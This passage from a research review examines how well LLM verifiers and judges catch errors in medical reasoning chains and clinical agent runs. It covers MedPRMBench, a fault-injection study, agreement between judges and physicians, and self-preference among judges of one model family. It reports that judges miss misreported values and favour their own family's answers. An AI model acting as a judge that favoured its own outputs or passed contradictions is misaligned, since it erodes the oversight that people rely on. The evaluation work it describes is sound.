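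The error types overlap. By the paper's definitions, an overlooked penicillin allergy could be a false medical fact, a missed safety check or a missing prerequisite. Results by type therefore depend partly on which label the physicians chose.

### One score for two kinds of mistake

The main measure is PRMScore, which comes from Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, an earlier benchmark of the same kind for mathematics. It is the mean of two F1 scores:

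$$\text{PRMScore} = \tfrac{1}{2}F1_{\text{wrong}} + \tfrac{1}{2}F1_{\text{right}}$$

The first F1 measures how well the verifier identifies wrong steps, and the second measures how well it identifies right ones. For example, a Qwen3-8B verifier that Zheng and colleagues trained scored 82.5 and 90.8, which average to about 86.6.

The results below are for the corrupted chains, in which about 37% of the steps are wrong. The first four rows show general or medical LLMs that Zheng and colleagues prompted to act as critics. Gemini's figure of about 85% is an estimate from its other scores.

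| Verifier | Wrong steps found | Right steps accepted | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 74.3% | 75.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.5% | about 85% | 63.6 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 39.9% | 75.8% | 57.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.7% | 15.9% | 39.0 |
| Med-PRM | 83.8% | 39.9% | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on MedPRMBench | 75.7% | 95.2% | 86.6 |
| Accepts everything | 0% | 100% | 38.5 |

QwQ-32B finds more wrong steps than any other verifier in the table, but only because it flags nearly every step. Its PRMScore is barely higher than that of a model that accepts every step. HuatuoGPT-o1 and Med-PRM have similar scores, but HuatuoGPT-o1 accepts most of the wrong steps, while Med-PRM flags most of the right ones. A developer choosing between them would need to know which kind of mistake is worse, and their PRMScores don't show which kind each one tends to make.

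The comparison may also be unfair to Med-PRM, which was trained to read retrieved medical passages along with each reasoning chain. Zheng and colleagues don't mention giving it any passages.

GPT-5.4 has the highest score of the 20 prompted models. Its miss rate is 21% and its false-alarm rate is 26%, so about a third of its flags on these chains are wrong. This is the nearest published measurement for judging RxEval's critic, which also comes from the GPT-5 series, but it's only a rough guide. The models in this test had to return only a list of plus and minus signs, whereas RxEval's critic works through nine checks and explains its objections. The format may matter, because GPT-5.4 scored about 80.5 on a subset of 800 questions when it could give each step a validity score.

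Gemini found only 41.5% of wrong steps, but it flagged the first wrong step in 67.8% of the corrupted chains. This is probably because one planted error often affects several later steps, which the benchmark also counts as wrong. Gemini may flag the step where the error enters and accept the ones that follow from it. That would often be enough for a system like RxEval, since one flagged step can send the whole chain back.

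RxEval would also need the share of entirely sound chains that a critic rejects, and the error rate for single steps is a poor guide to it. The trained Qwen verifier wrongly flags 4.8% of the right steps in corrupted chains. If it flagged steps in sound chains independently and at the same rate, it would flag at least one step in about a third of those chains, but it does so in only 2.0%. Right steps are evidently harder to recognise when there are errors around them. Zheng and colleagues report this figure only for verifiers they trained, so the paper doesn't show how many sound chains GPT-5.4 would reject.

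### What the trained verifier misses

The Qwen verifier has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 6,870 separate questions with the same kinds of planted error. Its overall score is high, but its detection rate varies widely by type of error. It found 97.5% of altered numbers, 86.4% of invented findings and 81.0% of steps that ignored the patient's context. It found 68.8% of missed safety checks, 67.2% of false medical facts and only 53.4% of missing prerequisites.

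Part of the pattern is familiar from Fox and colleagues' work on omissions. An altered number appears in the text, whereas a chain of reasoning with a missing kidney test looks complete. But this doesn't explain every result, because the verifier found 84.9% of the steps that left out possible diagnoses and often missed false medical facts, which are visible in the text but take knowledge to recognise.

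No such breakdown exists for GPT-5.4 and the other prompted models. The paper gives their scores by error type, but each score covers every step in any chain that contains that type of error. A chain with a missed safety check may also contain an altered number, and a model gets credit for finding either. GPT-5.4's score of 78.0 on chains with safety errors therefore doesn't mean it is good at finding the safety errors.

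Training on more examples of an error helps a verifier find it. Zheng and colleagues trained one version of the verifier without any chains that contained safety errors, and another on an equally large set that kept most of them. The second version found 20.2 percentage points more of the safety errors, but it also flagged 1.6 points more of the sound chains, and its PRMScore was only 0.6 points higher. In the same experiment with missing prerequisites, the second version found 7.4 points more of the errors, and its PRMScore was no higher.

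The levofloxacin chain's mistake about beta-lactams would probably count as a false medical fact. The paper includes a similar example in an optional prompt that the main tests didn't use. A woman with a penicillin allergy has a urinary infection, and one step advises against cephalexin, a cephalosporin, because of cross-reactivity. The prompt marks this step as wrong because it overgeneralises. But cephalexin shares a side chain with ampicillin, a penicillin, so avoiding it may be sensible. A single plus or minus label can't show that the advice is defensible but the reason is too broad.

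### Whether the verifier uses the patient's details

Zheng and colleagues kept each chain but replaced its question with an unrelated one of similar length from the same source. A chain about one patient's rash might now follow a description of another patient's headache. A verifier that compared the chain with the patient should have flagged many steps that it had accepted before. But the trained verifier gave the same verdict on 96.7% of steps, and even on 96.6% of those with planted errors of patient context.

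The verifier seems to judge mostly by the reasoning chain itself. The chain is enough to reveal some errors, since a false statement about a drug is false for every patient, and a contradiction between two steps is visible without the question. But an invented laboratory result is an error only because the question doesn't contain it. The verifier finds 86.4% of invented findings but seems to make little use of the question, so it is probably recognising how planted errors tend to read.

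A much cruder test supports this. The researchers trained a simple classifier on word frequencies and gave it single steps, without the question or the neighbouring steps. They matched right and wrong steps for length and position so that the classifier couldn't use either to tell them apart. It still reached a PRMScore of 67.6 on that sample, so a step's wording alone provides a fair amount of information about whether it is wrong.

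A verifier that makes little use of the question can't test whether a step agrees with the patient's record, however high its score. A prescribing system would need something like VeriFact's search or DOSSIER's queries for that, and could use the step-level verifier to find bad pharmacology and faulty inferences.

### What the physicians changed

Eighty-six physicians from leading Chinese hospitals reviewed the chains, nearly always with a second physician checking the first one's work. Their review clearly improved the training data. Without it, the verifier found 70.1% of wrong steps instead of 76.7%, and it objected to 5.6% of sound chains instead of 2.1%. PRMScore fell by only 1.7 points, another case in which the single number hides most of the change. (These are averages over three training runs, so they differ slightly from the figures in the table.)

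The physicians also judged 12.2% of the supposedly sound chains faulty and corrected them. The share was 17.7% for chains from case reports and 5.3% for LLM-written ones. The LLMs may have reasoned better, or their mistakes may be harder to spot. The verifier's results fit the second explanation, since it found 81.3% of the planted errors in the case-report chains and 69.1% in the LLM-written ones. However, the two groups use different kinds of question, so authorship may not explain the difference. The 69.1% figure is more relevant to RxEval, whose chains are all LLM-written.

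Two physicians separately labelled which steps were wrong for 1,000 questions from case reports, and agreed on 84.7% of the steps (Cohen's kappa 0.69). These figures may overstate their agreement, because both physicians saw the same proposed labels, and any they accepted counted as their own. The trained verifier matches the final labels on about 88% of the steps in corrupted chains. This doesn't show that it outperforms a doctor, because it learned from labels produced in the same way.

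LLMs also influenced the labels. When a physician proposed a correction, three LLMs voted on it, and Zheng and colleagues dropped the question if the vote went against the physician. This removed 1,600 of 14,982 candidate questions. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the voters and were later evaluated on the benchmark. The physician was probably right and the models wrong on some of the discarded questions, so the models' scores may be somewhat inflated.

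The final checks weren't perfect either. A spot check of 504 records found no further errors, but in the paper's own example of an invented finding, two of the four steps in the "sound" chain read only "Standard processing applied".

### Planted errors and natural ones

A verifier for prescribing would have to find mistakes that LLMs make unprompted. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that these may differ from planted ones, and suggest a physician-labelled set of natural errors as a test. The corrupted chains also have unusually many wrong steps (an average of 3.3 out of 9.6, compared with one in the levofloxacin chain), so a verifier has several chances to detect that something is wrong.

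Subtler errors seem somewhat harder to find. The researchers picked out 700 difficult questions whose planted errors scored low for severity and left the final answer unchanged. GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.4 to 72.8 on these. These questions are arguably the closest match to RxEval, where the chain always ends in the drug that the clinician ordered, even if the reasoning is poor.

Zheng and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about natural errors. They used their trained verifier to choose among Llama 3.1 8B's answers to MedQA questions, as Yun and colleagues had done with Med-PRM.

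| Way of choosing the answer | Trained Qwen verifier | Med-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no verifier | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Votes weighted by the verifier | 76.1% | 78.2% |
| Single chain with the best score | 73.1% | 77.0% |

Med-PRM was more useful on both counts, although its PRMScore is 30 points lower. Picking the chain that the Qwen verifier scored highest worked less well than taking a majority vote without the verifier. The two teams ran separate experiments, and Med-PRM had the advantage of retrieved passages and more MedQA questions in its training. Choosing an answer is also a different task from finding a wrong step. Still, the comparison suggests that skill at finding planted errors may carry over poorly to chains that a model writes naturally, as it did for EviGen's verifier.

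The test questions are also far simpler than a hospital record. They contain only text and average 917 characters, or roughly 150 words. RxEval's questions are usually many times longer, and full records can be longer still. Exam questions and case reports have already been edited down to the facts that matter. In a real record, a verifier would first have to find the creatinine result or past reaction that makes a step wrong, and MedPRMBench doesn't measure how often verifiers would miss such details.

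## Which medication errors LLM judges miss in a fault-injection study

A verifier for hospital prescribing has to check orders against patient records, and one wrong digit or patient number can matter. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested LLM judges on a simplified version of this job. A program planted errors in the work of AI agents, which are LLMs that look up data and place orders on their own, and the judges then reviewed that work. The judges checked actions instead of reasoning chains, but a prescribing verifier would have to catch several of the same errors, such as a tenfold overdose.

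### One planted error per run

The agents used MedAgentBench, a simulated record system with 100 de-identified patients and 300 tasks that physicians wrote. Some tasks only require the agent to find information, while others may require it to place an order, such as one for magnesium if the patient's level is low. Only three of the original tasks called for a drug, so Ghafouri added 15 on replacing magnesium or potassium.

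Two agents, based on the open-weight models gpt-oss 120B and Qwen3 32B, attempted every task twice. A run is everything the agent looked up, ordered and answered in one attempt. Ghafouri kept only runs that passed both the benchmark's grader, which has reference answers, and a stricter rule-based checker. The checker tests, among other things, whether the agent had the right patient, looked up the required laboratory result and ordered the correct dose. Where neither agent produced a suitable run, Ghafouri used a script that carried out the correct steps. This gave 193 correct runs, 56 of them scripted. Scripts produced 32 of the 34 runs with a medication order, so the judges reviewed very little prescribing by an agent.

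The program then made 416 faulty copies, each with one error of a known type. Six open-weight LLMs judged all the runs one at a time: two sizes of Qwen3, two of gpt-oss, Google's Gemma 3 27B, and its medically trained counterpart, MedGemma 27B. They also judged 60 copies with harmless changes, such as reordered fields, and these changes had little effect on their verdicts.

### Why a high detection rate can mean nothing

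Ghafouri's main measure is paired discrimination, taken from a similar study of customer-service agents, *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026). It is the difference between two flag rates:

$$\Delta = \text{share of faulty runs flagged} - \text{share of their correct originals flagged}$$

A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that flags everything scores 0, and so does one that guesses. (Fox and colleagues use the same name for a different measure, on which guessing scores 0.5.)

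One of Mohammadi's judges, a model with 8 billion parameters, flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also flagged all 100 of the correct ones, so the 99% doesn't show that it could tell faulty runs from correct ones.

Ghafouri's results contain a less obvious case. When the judges could read only the task and the agent's final answer, they flagged 89% of the 12 most dangerous errors. None of those errors changed the final answer, so the judges had no way to detect them. They were flagging runs indiscriminately, including 56% of the correct ones. Their paired discrimination on errors that left the answer unchanged was −0.01. (Ghafouri assigned the danger levels by rule, and no clinician reviewed them.)

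### What the judges needed to read

Ghafouri gave the judges more of each run in stages. The table shows the results when the judges were told to examine each step for errors. The 56% above comes from a more general instruction.

| What the judges could read | Δ, answer unchanged | Δ, answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The above and the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
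| The above and the record's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The above and the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The judges were much more reliable when they could see the record's responses, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. A judge that sees an order for potassium but not the patient's potassium result can't tell whether the order was needed.

Seeing the agent's reasoning didn't help the judges overall, and it made them worse at noticing when the agent had misreported a value from the record. Paired discrimination on those errors fell by 0.18. This may be because a fluent account makes a wrong value look checked. If so, RxEval's critic may be at similar risk, because the reasoning chains it checks consist largely of such accounts.

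Changing the instructions had less effect. A clinical safety checklist, the option most like RxEval's nine checks, raised paired discrimination by 0.02 for errors that left the answer unchanged and by 0.06 for errors that changed it.

### Misreported values and tenfold doses

When given the full run, the judges caught 84% of the errors on average and flagged 6% of the correct runs, the rates used in the earlier example of retries. The catch rate varied widely by type of error. The last two columns of the table show what a majority vote of the judges and the rule-based checker each caught.

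| Planted error | Number | Average judge | Majority of judges | Rule-based checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 99% | 100% | 30% |
| Order conflicts with the laboratory result | 60 | 78% | 85% | 100% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 60 | 49% | 35% | 70% |
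| Order reported as placed but never submitted | 60 | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| All errors | 416 | 84% | 87% | 71% |

The judges missed about half of the misreported values, which is worrying for reasoning chains because misquoting a result is the simplest grounding error. MedPRMBench's verifier did far better on altered numbers, but it had been trained on errors of the same kind. Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine in which the judge noted that the value contradicted the record but passed the run anyway. A system could avoid some of these misses by having the judge list every mismatch and a program flag any run that has one.

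Mohammadi found a similar weakness in a judge with 14 billion parameters. The judge caught every error that left the agent's reply unchanged, including refunds issued without an eligibility check. But it flagged only 18% of replies containing a promise the company had never made.

MedGemma missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges, including the general-purpose Gemma 3, missed none. Nine cases are too few to estimate a miss rate, but the result is a good reason to test a medical model before relying on it to check doses.

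The 95% detection rate for skipped laboratory checks overstates how well the judges detected them. Paired discrimination for these errors was at most 0.74, so the judges must have flagged at least a fifth of the correct originals too. In general, missing steps were harder to detect than wrong doses or units. The benchmark's grader accepted all 38 runs with a skipped check because the order itself was right.

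### Adding a rule-based checker

A majority of the judges caught 87% of the errors and the checker caught 71%. Flagging a run when either one objected caught 97%.

Combining the checker and the judges works because they miss different errors. The checker has no rule for whether a code refers to the right test or drug, so it missed every wrong code, while a majority of the judges caught them all. The checker caught every order that conflicted with a laboratory result, including the 15% that the majority missed. For every type of error except misreported values, one method or the other caught all the errors, so the 3% of errors that both missed, about a dozen runs, must all be misreported values.

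The 97% is probably optimistic for real prescribing. Ghafouri designed both the rules and the errors, and the medication tasks cover only two minerals with simple dosing rules. Correct runs were also included only if they passed the checker, so it couldn't raise a false alarm on them. The checker can find natural errors as well as planted ones. On the agents' unaltered work, it flagged 9 of the 587 runs that the grader had accepted. In all nine, the agent had rightly placed no order but hadn't looked up the result that would justify that decision.

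A hospital would have to write rules for hundreds of drugs, and a rule can be medically wrong. For example, a rule that blocked every beta-lactam for anyone with a penicillin allergy would repeat the levofloxacin chain's mistake for every such patient.

### Why six judges were little better than one

Combining all six judges raised paired discrimination only to about 0.85, from 0.81 for the best single judge. A majority of at least four judges caught 87% of the errors. If each judge caught 84% and they made their mistakes independently, a majority would catch about 94%.

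Misreported values account for most of the shortfall. The majority vote caught 95% of the errors when misreported values were excluded, but 35% when they were included. The average judge caught 49% with them included. The majority vote did worse because voting helps only when most of the judges are right.

Other studies have measured how much judges' mistakes overlap in general. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) calculated how many independent judges would provide as much information as a panel of *n*:

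$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Ten open-weight judges choosing the better of two chatbot answers had an average correlation between their errors (*ρ*) of 0.21, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and on similar tasks. Their correlation was 0.39, which made them worth 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. On one of the tests, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%.

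Asking the same judge several times helps even less. When Ghafouri's judges judged a run again, they gave the same verdict 93.4% of the time. In Mohammadi's study, taking the majority of three answers from one model was no better than using a single answer. Ghafouri's checker helped more than the extra judges because it works differently from an LLM, so it tends to fail on different runs.

### How many warnings would be true

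Ghafouri's test set has about two faulty runs for every correct one, a much higher error rate than we would expect in a hospital. When errors are rarer, a larger share of the warnings is false.

Gemma 3 27B, tied for the best judge, caught 85% of the errors. Its false-alarm rate was about 2.6%, or five of the 193 correct runs. Suppose it checks 10,000 runs and 1% of them are faulty:

- Of the 100 faulty runs, it flags 85.
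- Of the 9,900 correct runs, it flags about 257.

Only 85 of its 342 warnings, or 25%, point to a real error. If 5% of the runs were faulty, that share would be 63%.

Five false alarms are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be close to 6%, in which case only about one warning in eight would be real at the 1% error rate. The larger gpt-oss model had the highest detection rate, 96%, but choosing it would be a mistake because it also flagged 14% of the correct runs. At the same error rate, only about 6% of its warnings would be true.

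A reviewer can tolerate some false alarms if each takes a few seconds to dismiss. In a benchmark such as RxEval, a false alarm leads to a rewrite or a discarded timepoint, which matters less than interrupting a clinician.

### Agreement with physicians

Like MedPRMBench, Ghafouri's study used planted errors. Researchers can test judges on natural mistakes by comparing their verdicts with physicians', though physicians sometimes disagree with each other.

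One of the best results comes from the Mayo Clinic, where an AI assistant answered patients' questions about their operations. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) had two physicians review each of 1,285 exchanges, then compared the physicians' agreed verdicts with an LLM judge's. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, but the judge accepted 35 of the 357 answers the physicians considered incorrect (9.8%) and rejected 50 of the 928 they considered correct (5.4%).

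The study's conditions made the judge's task easier. The judge had a detailed decision tree and approved medical guidance, and "incorrect" included cases where the assistant failed to find an answer, which are probably easy to spot. Incorrect answers were also common, which helped raise the share of the judge's warnings that were right to 87%. If only 1% of the answers had been incorrect, about 14% of the warnings would have been right at the same miss and false-alarm rates.

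A kappa of 0.85 is near the top of the published range. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and compared kappa across ten of them, finding values from 0.59 to 0.88 with a median of 0.78. In one study, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.78 when it checked ordinary medical concepts but 0.24 when researchers had altered them. High agreement on ordinary material therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge will notice errors.

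Results were worse in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026), which tested six open-weight models on German hospital documents, including letters to cancer patients in which experts had marked the errors. The judge that found the most errors, a large Qwen model, missed 10% of the major and critical ones and raised many false alarms. A version of the same model that reasons before answering missed 38% with the same kind of prompt. MedGemma missed 87%, which makes chance a less likely explanation for its failure on overdoses, though the two studies used different tasks and prompts. Combining several models gave no measurable gain here either.

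An LLM judge and a clinician may reach the same verdict for different reasons. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) had LLMs judge whether chatbots' answers to medical questions left out anything important. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they cited the same omission in only 24.6% of cases. In 30.2% they cited entirely different omissions, and in the rest their concerns partly overlapped. For example, a clinician flagged that advice on lifting weights in pregnancy didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge flagged that it didn't explain when to stop exercising or which conditions make weightlifting unsafe.

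These percentages are approximate because another LLM, GPT-5 Mini, compared the reasons. The result still matters for any system that sends the judge's comments back to a writer because, as DeLucia and colleagues point out, the writer would address those comments but not the clinician's concern. Kappa wouldn't reveal this problem because it compares only the verdicts.

The judges' verdicts were also poor. Clinicians using them to catch 90% of the incomplete answers would still have had to review at least 90% of all answers. Adding examples to the prompt made the judges identify more omissions, but also made them dismiss omissions as unimportant more often. Ghafouri's judges similarly noted a contradiction but still passed the run.

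### Errors from the judge's own model family

RxEval's annotator and critic both come from the GPT-5 series, and Collaco and colleagues used one Gemini model as both assistant and judge. In their review, Li and colleagues argue that such pairings can hide errors because models in the same family tend to share training data and gaps in knowledge. A GPT judge may therefore accept a mistake in GPT's writing. This is plausible, but the review doesn't measure how often it happens.

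Judges no longer appeared to favour runs from their own model family once Ghafouri accounted for the type of error. Before that adjustment, they caught a smaller share of the errors in their own family's runs than in other families' runs, by 10 percentage points. A gap like this can arise if a judge's own family happens to have more runs with misreported values, which judges from every family often miss.

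The experiment also couldn't have ruled out shared blind spots, because a program planted the errors. When software multiplies a dose by ten, the error doesn't come from a gap in Qwen's knowledge, so there is no particular reason to expect a Qwen judge to miss it.

A better test uses mistakes that the models made themselves, as Jin and colleagues did in their medical-image study. They hid which model had written each answer, and adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each wrong answer was. A model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own.

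Favouritism is probably only part of the explanation. When the models answered the same questions again without being shown the earlier answer, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time, so they seem to have been unable to detect the error. Even after five rounds of answering and checking with feedback, between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had the verifier's approval.

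That experiment tested models on their own errors but not on those of other models in the same family. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that verifiers are biased towards accepting wrong solutions from both sources. Strong reasoning models benefited least from checking their own work and most from cross-family verification.

Newer models also rate their own work highly. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising physicians and then rank all eight answers. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. All eight did this, even though the answers were anonymous, and revealing which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect. No physician ranked the answers, so a model may sometimes have been right to prefer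 its own. The study also doesn't show whether the models overlooked errors.

Using a critic from another model family should help, but perhaps only modestly. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that repeated reviews by one model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. Hossain and colleagues found almost no benefit from switching between leading companies' models. Errors correlated at 0.42 between top models from different companies and at 0.40 among three Gemini models. The error correlation between top models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07, but the small models were much less accurate.

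Some biases seem common to LLMs in general. Every judge that Pakull and colleagues tested favoured LLM-written discharge summaries over human-written ones, and some favoured them more strongly than the judge that had written them.

Chen and colleagues could test for shared blind spots by having a model from another family review a sample of the chains that RxEval's critic accepted. A physician could then read the chains on which that model and the critic disagreed. The physician could also read some on which they agreed, because models from every family may have learned the levofloxacin chain's mistake from clinical writing.
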